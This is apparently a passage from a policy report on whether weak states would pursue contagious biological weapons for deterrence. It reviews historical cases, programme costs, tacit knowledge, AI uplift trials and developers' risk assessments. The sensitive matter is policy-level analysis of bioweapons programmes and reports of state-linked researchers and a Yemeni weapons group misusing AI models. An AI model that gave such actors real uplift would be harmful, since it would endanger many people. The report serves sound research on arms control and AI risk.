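The United States also made threats. On 9 January 1991 James Baker, the secretary of state, met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. He brought a letter in which President George H. W. Bush warned of terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oilfields. Baker added that using such weapons would threaten the regime's survival. He later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons, although Bush had privately decided against it.

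Iraq fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities during the war, none with a chemical or biological warhead. The US Department of Defense's *Biological Warfare Investigation* (2001) had no specific report of biological weapons use against coalition troops to investigate. But Iraq set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, which Bush's letter had also forbidden. Since Saddam ignored that part of the warning, the warning can't fully explain why he didn't use chemical or biological weapons.

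Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, studied Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003. He concluded that American and Israeli deterrence had some effect on Saddam but was not the main reason for his restraint. Saddam thought he could hit Israel with unconventional weapons and planned to do so under certain conditions, which never arose. Golov cautions that this evidence is limited, because Saddam had ordered his staff not to document secret projects and appointed a committee to erase the records of his weapons of mass destruction.

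The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents What We Now Know About Saddam's Iraq* concludes the opposite, that deterrence succeeded, though it credits several factors rather than any single policy. It rejects technical problems as an explanation for Iraq's restraint. In January 1991, Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, told Saddam that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready, and the missile attacks on Israel and Saudi Arabia showed that Iraq could reach its targets. But Kamel was reporting to a dictator and may not have been telling the truth. Other analysts give more weight to broken communications, collapsing supply lines and doubts about whether the munitions would work.

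Golov and his opponents may disagree less than they appear to. If Saddam was saving the weapons to respond to a nuclear attack or a march on Baghdad, he would have had a good reason to wait, because using them earlier might have provoked either one. That reason would be fear of retaliation, even if no particular American or Israeli warning had caused it.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, judged that Saddam believed weapons of mass destruction had saved his regime several times. He thought that chemical weapons had halted Iranian offensives in the 1980s and that his arsenal had kept the coalition from advancing beyond Kuwait in 1991. President George H. W. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, gave other reasons for stopping: the United Nations had authorised only the liberation of Kuwait, the coalition would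 probably have broken up, and they did not want to occupy Iraq. These reasons are enough to explain the decision, so it is hard to credit Iraq's weapons with much influence on it.

Saddam's belief that such weapons had saved him may matter more to what attracts weak states than whether they actually did. A ruler who believes this will want them again, and others may copy him. But according to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam hoped to develop a nuclear capability gradually and otherwise intended to concentrate on ballistic missiles and tactical chemical weapons, mainly because of Iran. Although probably few leaders had more faith in the protective power of such weapons, he gave priority to ones he could aim.

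### The disclosures of 1995

The world learned most of this only because of United Nations inspectors. For four years after the war, Iraq denied having had an offensive biological programme. In 1995 it admitted to producing and loading biological weapons, first under pressure from the inspectors and then more fully after Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan that August. The missile reserve also became known that year.

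Iraqi officials told the inspectors that the country's strategic chemical and biological weapons had been part of a deterrent strategy. The inspectors found evidence that Iraq had also planned to use them in surprise attacks. Deterrence is the most respectable motive that a government caught with biological weapons can offer, and Koblentz sensibly concludes that states have an incentive to describe their programmes as deterrents or as a reaction to another country's.

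The two purposes are compatible because the same missile can be used to start a war or to retaliate against an attack. This makes it hard for a weak state to reassure neighbours who remember the Iraqi example.

### Open threats from Syria and Egypt

Governments have very rarely threatened in public to use biological weapons. One exception came on 23 July 2012, during Syria's civil war, when the foreign ministry's spokesman, Jihad Makdissi, said that the country would never use chemical or biological weapons against its own people. He said that the army was guarding the weapons and would use them only against external aggression. This was a clear attempt at deterrence by punishment. Almost immediately, the ministry issued an amended text suggesting that Syria had not admitted to having any such weapons.

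Outsiders already believed that Syria had a large chemical arsenal. The evidence for a biological one was much weaker, so the chemical weapons probably gave the statement its force. Israel began bombing targets in Syria in January 2013, and Syria did not respond with chemical or biological weapons. In August of that year a sarin attack near Damascus killed large numbers of civilians, and the United States prepared to strike. Syria avoided the strike by agreeing to surrender its declared chemical weapons, which was the most use the government got from its arsenal. Western governments never invaded, but they had plenty of other reasons not to, including recent experience in Iraq.

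Egypt made a narrower threat, to retaliate in kind, as the British and Americans had secretly prepared to do. In the early 1970s President Anwar Sadat reportedly said that Egypt had biological weapons in cold storage and would use them if Israel used such weapons first. He did not suggest that Egypt would start an epidemic in response to a conventional Israeli attack. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* notes an American allegation that Egypt had a stockpile by 1972. By the end of 2014 the State Department had no information that Egypt was engaged in activities the BWC prohibits.

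### Current accusations

The US State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) covers events in 2024 and distinguishes carefully between four countries.

The State Department assesses that North Korea has a dedicated national programme of offensive biological weapons, has had some capability since at least the 1960s and is violating the BWC. Its report does not explain what the programme is for. The only delivery methods it describes as probably within North Korea's reach are small-scale and suited to covert attacks. North Korea now has nuclear weapons and advertises them constantly, so it has little need for a biological deterrent.

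The US State Department believes that Russia also maintains an offensive programme, in violation of the treaty. It believes Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and can now produce and deploy biological weapons "to support a range of military objectives". It points to continuing renovation at a military institute near Moscow that once worked on viruses as weapons. Russia denies this, and its annual declarations to other treaty members have consistently reported nothing new in its defensive research.

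In the most recent public accusation against Russia, European governments reported in February 2026 that a natural toxin had killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) describes it as a potent neurotoxin from poison dart frogs. Stricker (2026) wants inspections of suspect Russian sites, and penalties if Moscow refuses them. If the finding is correct, the toxin was a weapon for killing an opponent without an obvious culprit, and it gave Russia no deterrent against foreign attack.

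The accusation against China is more limited. The State Department believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, but says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated it. That programme reportedly included plague, which is contagious. Current concerns are about military research on toxins, and the State Department says China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) says that China has consistently supported the complete prohibition of all weapons of mass destruction.

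Iran is the most interesting of the four for the argument about weak states. The State Department assesses that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and could use legitimate medical and defensive work to produce lethal agents if its leaders asked. It does not say that Iran has a weapons programme, and it is unknown whether the leaders have ordered anyone to preserve this option. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that American intelligence used stronger language in March 2025, calling it very likely that Iran aimed to continue offensive research.

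In December 2025, Iran International, a London-based Persian-language broadcaster hostile to the Iranian government, cited anonymous sources who said that the Revolutionary Guard was adapting missiles to carry chemical and biological agents. One source described these as a "complementary deterrent factor" alongside the conventional missile force. *Deprived of Nukes, Iran Will Likely Ramp Up Its Chemical and Biological* (2026), from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, predicts that Iran will upgrade such warheads now that Israel and the United States have largely derailed its nuclear strategy.

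This is the closest match in the current record to the behaviour that the argument predicts. A state that fears attack and has lost its route to the bomb is said to be turning to biological weapons. But the sources are anonymous, the outlet is partisan, and the BESA Center is forecasting what Iran will do, not reporting what it has done. The reports also group chemical and biological agents together, and nothing in them suggests that the agents are contagious. Putting the agents in missile warheads would suggest, if anything, that Iran wanted to choose where the harm fell. The reports did not prevent the war either. The United States and Israel attacked less than three months after the reports appeared, because they either did not believe them or were not frightened enough by them.

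### Why states start programmes

In the fullest recent attempt to explain these programmes, Cross and Carus acknowledge that in most cases nobody knows exactly why a state started one. The decisions were secret, and governments rarely say much about them even decades later. Historians know that Mussolini came to support Italy's programme, for example, but not whether he knew about it when it began. With that caveat, Cross and Carus identify three main influences: how useful leaders think the weapons would be, pressure from inside the bureaucracy, and threats at home or abroad.

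Cross and Carus give most weight to usefulness, which in their view has mostly meant covert killing. Most programmes since the Second World War have belonged to intelligence and security services and focused on assassination. The known assassinations used toxins, which suit killing one person because they do not spread. Cross and Carus know of only one case in which anyone considered an infectious agent instead.

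Bureaucratic pressure is the least familiar of the three. Individual scientists did much to create the programmes in Britain, Canada, Japan, Rhodesia, South Africa and the United States. They saw that disease could in theory be a weapon, but seldom had more than a vague idea of what it would achieve. Some programmes began before their backers had found a military purpose for them. This complicates any theory, including the one tested here, that assumes a government deliberately chooses a deterrent. A weak state might acquire a contagious weapon because an ambitious adviser promised one, and only later decide to use it as a deterrent.

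Fear of foreign enemies did motivate some programmes, especially before the BWC came into force, but it was usually fear that the enemy had biological weapons. Poland may be an exception. It started its programme in the 1930s, when it lay between Germany and the Soviet Union and was weaker than both. Cross and Carus cannot tell whether Poland wanted to counter a suspected Soviet programme or to have a covert weapon against an occupying army. The second purpose would make sense for a state that expected to lose, but a weapon meant for secret resistance after an invasion would not help prevent one.

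Cross and Carus almost entirely rule out signalling and prestige as motives, because governments keep these programmes so secret. They also see no evidence that any state now considers having biological weapons an effective answer to an adversary's. The historical record mostly supports them on deterrence. Leaders in Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Egypt have sometimes hoped for a deterrent effect, but none of the four states clearly deterred a conventional attack this way, and none is known to have relied on a contagious agent.

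They argue less convincingly that states would have used biological weapons more often in war if the weapons had military or strategic value. That reasoning is fair for a battlefield weapon, but a deterrent succeeds when nobody uses it, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The rarity of biological attacks therefore can't show that the weapons are worthless for deterrence. The rarity of open biological threats is better evidence, because a state that wanted to deter others would have had to threaten them openly.

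Few governments in the record were in the position the argument describes, either. Most of the states with large programmes had nuclear weapons or powerful allies, and those that had neither were usually more worried about rebels and dissidents than about invasion. Cross and Carus point out that great advances in the life sciences have not so far led to more state programmes, which suggests that capability alone does not make states want a weapon. But their cases provide little evidence about how a government would act if it expected to be overthrown from abroad, had no prospect of a nuclear weapon and could suddenly get a biological one.

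## What a programme costs and what AI changes

The fourth premise of the argument is that AI makes an uncontrollable weapon cheap enough for a weak state to obtain. The best-known estimates of what biological weapons cost largely leave out people, time and skill, which seem to have been the expensive parts. If those estimates were right, biological weapons would have been cheap for more than half a century, with little need for AI. Yet only about two dozen countries have tried to make them since 1900, and most of those never produced an effective weapon. Lack of interest explains some of this, and the omitted expenses seem to explain some of it too.

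### The published estimates

The most quoted figures come from a 1969 United Nations study, which put the cost of causing civilian casualties at $1 per square kilometre with biological weapons and $800 with nuclear ones. According to Koblentz, the study's figures were $600 for chemical weapons and about $2,000 for conventional ones. The study's method is unknown, so nobody can tell whether these figures include the years of research a state must pay for before it has a weapon. They also depend on an assumed number of casualties, and there had been very few real attacks on which to base it.

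An American estimate for Iraq is more useful because it covers a whole programme. Koblentz reports that in March 1991 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the cost at $100 million to $200 million, or very roughly $240 million to $480 million in today's prices. The agency thought that a state could get a significant capability for less than $100 million if it did not duplicate facilities as Iraq had. But the agency made this estimate four years before Iraq admitted to having produced biological weapons, when it knew the programme only from the outside.

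These figures suggest that biological weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a simple biological weapons plant would cost $10 million, and that facilities to make material for nuclear bombs would cost hundreds of millions. Defence against biological weapons is expensive. Koblentz wrote that a new vaccine cost $300 million to $400 million to develop, more than the estimate for Iraq's entire programme.

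A weak state with a modest defence budget could afford what Iraq spent. But Iraq's money bought a limited stock of non-contagious weapons that it never used and that did little, if anything, to protect it. The programme also cost at least ten times as much as a single plant, so equipment may have been a small part of the total. A government could learn very little from these figures about the cost of a contagious weapon that an adversary would believe in.

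### Staff, time and money in the largest programmes

The two largest programmes cost far more than Iraq's. The United States spent over $40 million on facilities and equipment between 1942 and March 1945, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United States Biological Overview*. That is about $750 million in today's money. About 4,000 people were working on the programme by the end of the war.

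*Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) cites the defector Ken Alibek's estimate that the Soviet programme employed about 70,000 scientists and technicians. Biopreparat itself employed about 40,000 people, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. Brian Finlay, writing for the Stimson Center, puts the total at 60,000. Alibek's figure includes about 10,000 scientists who worked on weapons against crops and livestock, so the effort directed at people was very large but smaller than the total suggests.

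*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the start of the Soviet programme to 1928 and the start of its massive expansion to the end of 1971. After that it had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Soviet budgets are hard to convert into dollars, but staff pay gives a rough sense of scale. If Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers had each cost $50,000 a year in today's money, their pay alone would have come to $450 million a year, close to the upper estimate for Iraq's whole programme.

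The results were modest for such an effort. Leitenberg reports that in 1990, after nearly two decades of work with modern genetics, the Soviet stockpile still consisted of traditional strains. The delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska.

A weak state could make do with a smaller programme than the one Soviet planners designed for a world war, so small programmes are a fairer comparison. Most past programmes had fewer than 100 staff, so a cheap one is possible, but judging by their record it will probably fail.

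### Tacit knowledge

Many programmes achieved little even though the materials and the science were within reach. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the most developed explanation in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), where she argues that a programme can gather the right information and expertise and still fail. Her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with that of the cult Aum Shinrikyo.

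Much of her argument concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues, and that written instructions don't fully convey. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she gives the example of biologists who say their cells look happy. An experienced worker can see this at a glance but would struggle to explain it to a beginner. People who have this knowledge often don't know they have it, so they can't write it down.

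Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks tacit knowledge matters more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons use a few materials with predictable physical properties, whereas living organisms change and react to small differences in their surroundings and handling. Skill with one disease agent also transfers poorly to another, so a programme that fails with one agent and switches to another has to start learning again.

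She and a colleague interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. When the Soviet Union opened a new virology institute in the 1970s, it recruited leading civilian virologists, and experienced weapons scientists from another institute trained them. The recruits still spent about five years learning the skills specific to weapons work. The Americans started with no experienced colleagues to learn from. They told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough about their agents, although the programme could draw on the country's best universities.

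Koblentz cites a shorter estimate of two to three years for turning a disease agent into a weapon. The estimates are compatible if the shorter one describes a team that already has the skills, but a weak state starting from nothing would be closer to the Americans' position. Hiring foreign specialists might help. *Bioweapons from Russia* repeats press reports from the 1990s that Iran offered former Soviet specialists up to $5,000 a month, when senior scientists in Russia earned about $100. Most refused, though Russian scientists said that at least five colleagues had gone.

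Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. Several first said it would be easy. When she asked them to go through the work stage by stage, they kept thinking of more specialists the group would need and became much less sure. This evidence is limited and informal, but it suggests that experts can underestimate how much of their own skill a beginner lacks.

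### Organisation

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames management as well as a lack of skill, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book. The American programme had poor coordination, a low priority and repeated reorganisations. In the Soviet Union, central planning, political interference and secrecy led staff to concentrate on following approved procedures, and sometimes to fake results. Both countries suffered long delays when they tried to move work between sites, because documents alone did not transfer the necessary knowledge.

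A weak state that fears discovery will want to divide its scientists into small groups that know little about one another. But tacit knowledge spreads through close and prolonged contact, so this secrecy also slows the work. If the state is ruled by a dictator, scientists who are afraid to report failure make the problem worse. The same reviews mention a study of the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes in which fear of the leader led to unrealistic promises about progress.

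The argument has limits. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only the American and Soviet programmes as successes, and even those as limited ones, although Iraq did load biological agents into weapons. Her cases also come from the last century. Eden asks whether her conclusions will still hold with new tools such as gene editing, which the book does not discuss. He suggests finding out exactly which skills each new tool makes unnecessary, a sensible approach to AI as well.

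Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself doubted that AI would remove the barrier. In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), she argued that new tools create new problems, which people need new expertise to solve. This was a reasonable inference from earlier technologies, but she made it before almost all of the experiments that have tested it.

### Tests with novices

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person or team does a task with AI than without it. To measure it, they need a comparison group, usually people who can use the internet but not AI.

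In RAND's 2024 red-team study, one of the first, small teams played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models were early ones and often refused to help.

Later trials took place in real laboratories. In 2025 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a standard, harmless task. Those who could use AI seemed to do somewhat better than those who had only the internet, but ten people are too few to show much.

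Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Each participant worked alone on five tasks representing the skills needed for advanced work with viruses. The researchers randomly gave 76 participants access to the internet only, and 77 access to both the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025.

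Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may still have helped people get further, since the AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks and usually completed more of the intermediate steps. Combining all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

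During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. A government that has only read about AI might overestimate its help, as the first group did.

The trial partly supports both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Nearly everyone failed, despite good equipment and unlimited access to written information. Yet five people learned enough in eight weeks, with no teacher and no AI, to complete the core tasks. These tasks required only basic skills, far short of those needed to make a weapon, but the result suggests that a determined beginner can pick up some tacit knowledge without being taught. The models available now are also much more capable than those in the trial, so it is better evidence about 2025 than about what a government could use today.

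Results are very different in tests on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though they did worse than the AI models alone. Novices evidently gain a great deal from AI when answering questions and far less when doing the work by hand, as the theory of tacit knowledge would predict.

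### Tests with experts

Expert-level tests mostly measure a model's knowledge, not what it enables a person to do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. The result matters because these questions cover practical experience that textbooks often leave out. Some of what people used to call tacit knowledge has apparently been written down, or else a model can work it out. But even when a model can correctly explain why an experiment failed, somebody still has to notice the problem, describe it accurately and repeat the experiment.

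Fewer studies have measured how much AI helps people who are already experts. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving some only the internet and others its GPT-4 model as well. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

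By 2026 the effect was clearer. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctoral-level training wrote plans for a dangerous scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The judges considered none of the plans fully viable. This is the closest published test to a state's situation, but it measured only planning on paper. A government would most want to know how much AI helps experienced biologists in a laboratory, and no public trial appears to have measured that.

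### The developers' assessments

AI companies now assess the danger from their own models, and their conclusions have become less reassuring. Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's assessment, Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview probably could, and that it could save even experts substantial time. With safeguards in place, Anthropic still judged the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible".

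Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that the company's 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance for today's models. Its tests no longer rule out such help, which is different from showing that the models provide it.

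A developer's judgment of its own product calls for some caution, because the company has a commercial reason to play down the danger but may also gain from a reputation for powerful models. Anthropic's admission is somewhat credible because it led to restrictions that make its newer models less useful to legitimate biologists.

The newest concern is about AI agents that can operate specialised biological software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that the combination may have abilities that tests of the agent or the software alone would miss, and that it could increase the speed and scale of harmful work. The paper is explicitly preliminary and describes possible effects rather than measured ones.

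### Misuse and AI-generated viruses

Anthropic's September report is also some of the first public evidence of how scientists connected to governments use AI. It describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, several of them linked to state programmes or institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not name the countries or institutions, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

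Claude's help varied widely. In one case it was mostly clerical, because safeguards had limited the researcher to older, weaker models. In another, a recent model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in states it considers adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses.

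The cases show that scientists working for governments want the best American models and will go to some trouble to get them, though Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It is unclear how much difference AI made, because Anthropic can see what its users type but not what happens in their laboratories, and nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without AI.

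The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) mentions a Google report about one user who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. The Initiative's paper also warns that a government's use of dual-purpose biological tools reveals almost nothing about its intentions.

In the same month, AI-generated viruses became a subject of policy debate. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) responded to recent work in which scientists had used AI to produce novel viruses, and called for several layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons become undeniably advanced. The work matters here mainly because trained scientists with laboratories did it, and a government can employ such people. But past programmes took years to get from a scientific demonstration to a weapon, and this work is not evidence that AI has shortened that step.

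### Novices and states

Most of these tests were designed with terrorists or lone attackers in mind. They measure whether AI can make an untrained person dangerous. A state already has scientists, laboratories and money, and it can send people abroad to study. If the 1993 estimate of more than 100 capable countries was right, a lack of basic capability has not been most governments' main obstacle for decades.

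The difference could make AI less useful to a state, because experts have less to learn from it than beginners do, or more useful, because experts can ask better questions, recognise wrong answers and act on right ones. The two tests with experts tend to support the second possibility. So does the poor result for novices in the laboratory, where many had good information that they could not use. If this is right, AI could help a government more than the disappointing trials with students suggest. This is an inference from a few tests, most of them on paper.

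AI could change four things for a state. The table separates what people have observed from what they can only infer.

| Possible change | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller teams | A weapons group in Yemen used AI in place of software engineers | AI could also replace some laboratory specialists |
| Less time | AI speeds up paperwork, and sped up one of the five tasks in the novice trial | AI could take years off a weapons programme |
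| Fewer visible purchases | None from a biological programme | Better planning could mean fewer failed experiments and less equipment |
| Fewer defectors | Insiders exposed the Soviet and Iraqi programmes | A smaller team would have fewer people who could expose it |

The best-supported effect of AI is that it lets a programme use a smaller team, but the evidence comes from conventional weapons. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, each with its own role, such as writing code or checking it. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. The group already had expertise and access to hardware. AI replaced software engineers, and writing software is what it does best, so the case is weak evidence about whether AI could replace people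 at a laboratory bench.

The time AI saves depends on whether it speeds up laboratory work as well as desk work. As an invented example, suppose a programme would take five years, with 30% of that spent on desk work (reading, planning and analysis) and the rest on laboratory work. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, the programme takes 5 × (0.7 + 0.03) = 3.65 years. Even if the desk work took no time, the laboratory work would still take 3.5 years. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast and also halves the laboratory time, the total falls to 5 × (0.35 + 0.03) = 1.9 years.

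Either result would still be too slow for a government that began in the middle of a crisis, which was Kahn's point about the Doomsday Machine. But a two-year programme could fit between a first attack and a second, a lesson other governments might draw from the 2025 and 2026 strikes on Iran. Whether AI can speed up the laboratory work therefore matters much more than how well it answers questions.

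Smaller teams could make a programme much easier to keep secret. Suppose that each person who knows about a programme has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 9,000 people, the chance of exposure in a year is 1 − 0.9999⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 59%. With 90 people, it is about 0.9% in a year and about 9% over ten years. Real defections are not independent, and a few senior people know far more than the rest. The director who defected from the Soviet programme in 1989 would probably have been part of a much smaller one too.

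Purchases reveal less about a biological weapons programme than about a nuclear one. Biology equipment has so many civilian uses that buying it was never a clear warning sign, so AI can't make purchases much less revealing. Using AI may even leave a new kind of trace. Anthropic notes that some researchers inadvertently revealed sensitive work to Claude, and that companies like itself can now see things that governments cannot. They lose that view when a state runs an AI model on its own computers.

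AI seems least likely to solve organisational problems. A model can't make a frightened scientist tell a dictator that the programme is failing, or make rival ministries cooperate. A small team would have fewer such problems, because it would have less knowledge to pass between sites and fewer managers to mislead. But it would depend more on each member and on the AI, which still makes mistakes. Two or three people may be unable to spot those mistakes in areas where they lack the skills themselves.

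Governments might also act on beliefs about AI before anyone knows whether those beliefs are true. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's article argues that China could misread an American lead in AI as a sign of hostile intentions and revise its view of whether the United States wants biological weapons. A weak state could similarly misjudge its own prospects. Ambitious scientists have persuaded governments to start biological programmes before, and a minister would find it hard to contradict one who promises that AI has made the work quick and cheap. Such a programme could cause a laboratory accident or provoke an attack even if it never produced a usable weapon.

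## How lower barriers would change a weak state's choice

Even a cheap weapon is a poor choice if something else would protect the state better, so the argument also needs its fifth premise, that no available alternative would. The table compares a contagious weapon with the main alternatives, using rough judgements about a typical weak state. "Control" means whether the state can aim, limit and stop the harm. "Visibility" means how easily it can show an adversary what it has.

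| Option | Cost | Control | Visibility | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high, often over many years | Good | High after a test | Sanctions or attack before they are ready, caution afterwards |
| Ability to build nuclear weapons quickly | High | Good, since there is nothing to release | Fairly high | Sanctions, sabotage or attack |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Mostly good | Low unless the state reveals them | Protective equipment, sanctions, air strikes |
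| Missiles and cheap drones | Low to moderate | Good | High | Air defences, strikes on launchers and factories |
| Cyberattack | Low to moderate | Varies | Low | Repairs, sanctions, attacks in kind |
| A powerful patron | Little money, but a loss of independence | Depends on the patron | High | Caution, if the adversary believes the patron |
| Contagious weapon | Low by reputation | None after release | Low | Disarming attack, isolation, medical preparations |

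Missiles and drones have the advantage that a state can parade them, test them, or fire a few as a warning and then stop, so an adversary can see both the threat and how to end it. A cyberattack is harder to use as a threat, because an adversary that learns which weakness the state would exploit can repair it. A state trying to prove that it possesses a disease faces a more serious version of this problem.

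A contagious weapon is harder to control than the alternatives and has no clear advantage over them except, possibly, price. The best argument for it is reach, since an epidemic might threaten the population of a distant great power, which drones and short-range missiles cannot do. A state that fears its neighbour has little use for that reach. The weapon therefore makes most sense for the few governments that fear a distant superpower and have neither long-range missiles nor a patron.

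### Whether states substitute one weapon for another

If biological weapons are a substitute for nuclear ones, states should pursue them when they cannot get the bomb and lose interest in them once they have it. Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested this idea with data on 187 countries between 1945 and 2000. By their count, 33 states pursued chemical weapons and 31 obtained them, while 16 pursued biological weapons and 11 obtained them.

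Horowitz and Narang used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a state is to start pursuing a weapon in a given year and how much other factors multiply that likelihood. States that were pursuing nuclear weapons were about 2.3 times as likely as others to start pursuing biological ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the model included wealth, land borders, nuclear-armed allies, treaty membership and domestic unrest. States that already had nuclear weapons had almost no likelihood of starting a biological programme. Horowitz and Narang concluded that the weapons are complements while states are pursuing them, but that once states have the bomb, they lose interest in the others and sometimes give them up.

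Even if this is correct, it describes governments that wanted several kinds of weapons of mass destruction at once. It doesn't quite support the argument about weak states, which depends on governments settling for biological weapons because they could not get nuclear ones.

The result may also be wrong. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, found that the near-zero figure comes largely from the model leaving out states that already have biological weapons, since they cannot start pursuing them. Five of the nine nuclear powers in the data already had biological weapons when they got the bomb, which left very few cases for testing whether the bomb reduces demand. Horowitz and Narang had also run their analysis on an incomplete data file. When Poor Toulabi used the data they had published, the link between pursuing nuclear weapons and pursuing biological ones was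 no longer significant even in the simplest model.

Poor Toulabi then built a new dataset, tracing each allegation to its original source, and found fewer programmes. In these data, having nuclear weapons made no significant difference to whether a state pursued biological ones. States pursuing nuclear weapons were still about 2.6 times as likely to pursue biological weapons in the simplest model, but this link disappeared when he included the other factors. A country's wealth also made almost no difference, which counts against the theory that biological weapons are weapons for the poor.

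A nuclear-armed ally may matter more. In the same analysis, states with one were about 60% less likely to start pursuing biological weapons. This fits the idea that protected states have less need for such weapons, though their allies may also have forbidden them. Horowitz and Narang's data show no significant effect, so the finding depends on which list of weapons programmes is right.

All these estimates are fragile because the events are rare. Horowitz and Narang's data contain only five countries that pursued nuclear and biological weapons at the same time, so a few judgements about which countries had a programme can change the result. Poor Toulabi doubts that regression suits the subject. When he looked instead for combinations of conditions that preceded programmes, he found that domestic unrest often mattered, and that the pursuit of nuclear weapons mattered in only a handful of cases.

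Iran is the current example of a state that came close to a bomb and lost the option to an attack. This has hardly ever happened, so researchers can learn little about such cases from statistical studies.

### Iran after the attacks on its nuclear programme

Before June 2025, Iran could have built a nuclear bomb fairly quickly but had not done so. Political scientists call the protection a state hopes to get from this position latent nuclear deterrence, the subject of *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. It did not protect Iran, whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States attacked that June. Three months earlier, Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had told a Senate committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. In June, President Trump replied, "I don't care what she said" (Michigan Public, 2025).

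In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader and a former defence minister, said on Iranian television that if he could go back to the 1990s he would support building a nuclear bomb. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, opens with this remark. Iran could have aimed such a bomb, unlike the uncontrollable deterrents this report considers.

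Since the war began in February 2026, Iran's most visible effort has gone into missiles. By May, American intelligence believed that Iran had regained access to as many as 70% of its launchers, according to a New York Times report cited by All Israel News. In November, CBS News' *Trump says next move on Iran may not come until 2027* reported that Iranian state television had shown off a new launcher for two liquid-fuelled missiles. The commander responsible boasted of "surprises". States publicise weapons in this way when they want an adversary to notice them.

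Iran also had the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. In June 2026 it reached a framework agreement with the United States to reopen the strait and set terms for further nuclear talks. Ynetnews reported that Israeli officials considered the deal a failure and feared it would release billions of dollars to Tehran. The threat to shipping was almost the opposite of a contagious weapon. Everyone could see it, it gave third countries a reason to want a settlement, and Iran could offer to end it. The agreement did not bring a stable peace. In November unknown attackers hit two tankers in the strait, and American jets struck a missile site on an island there.

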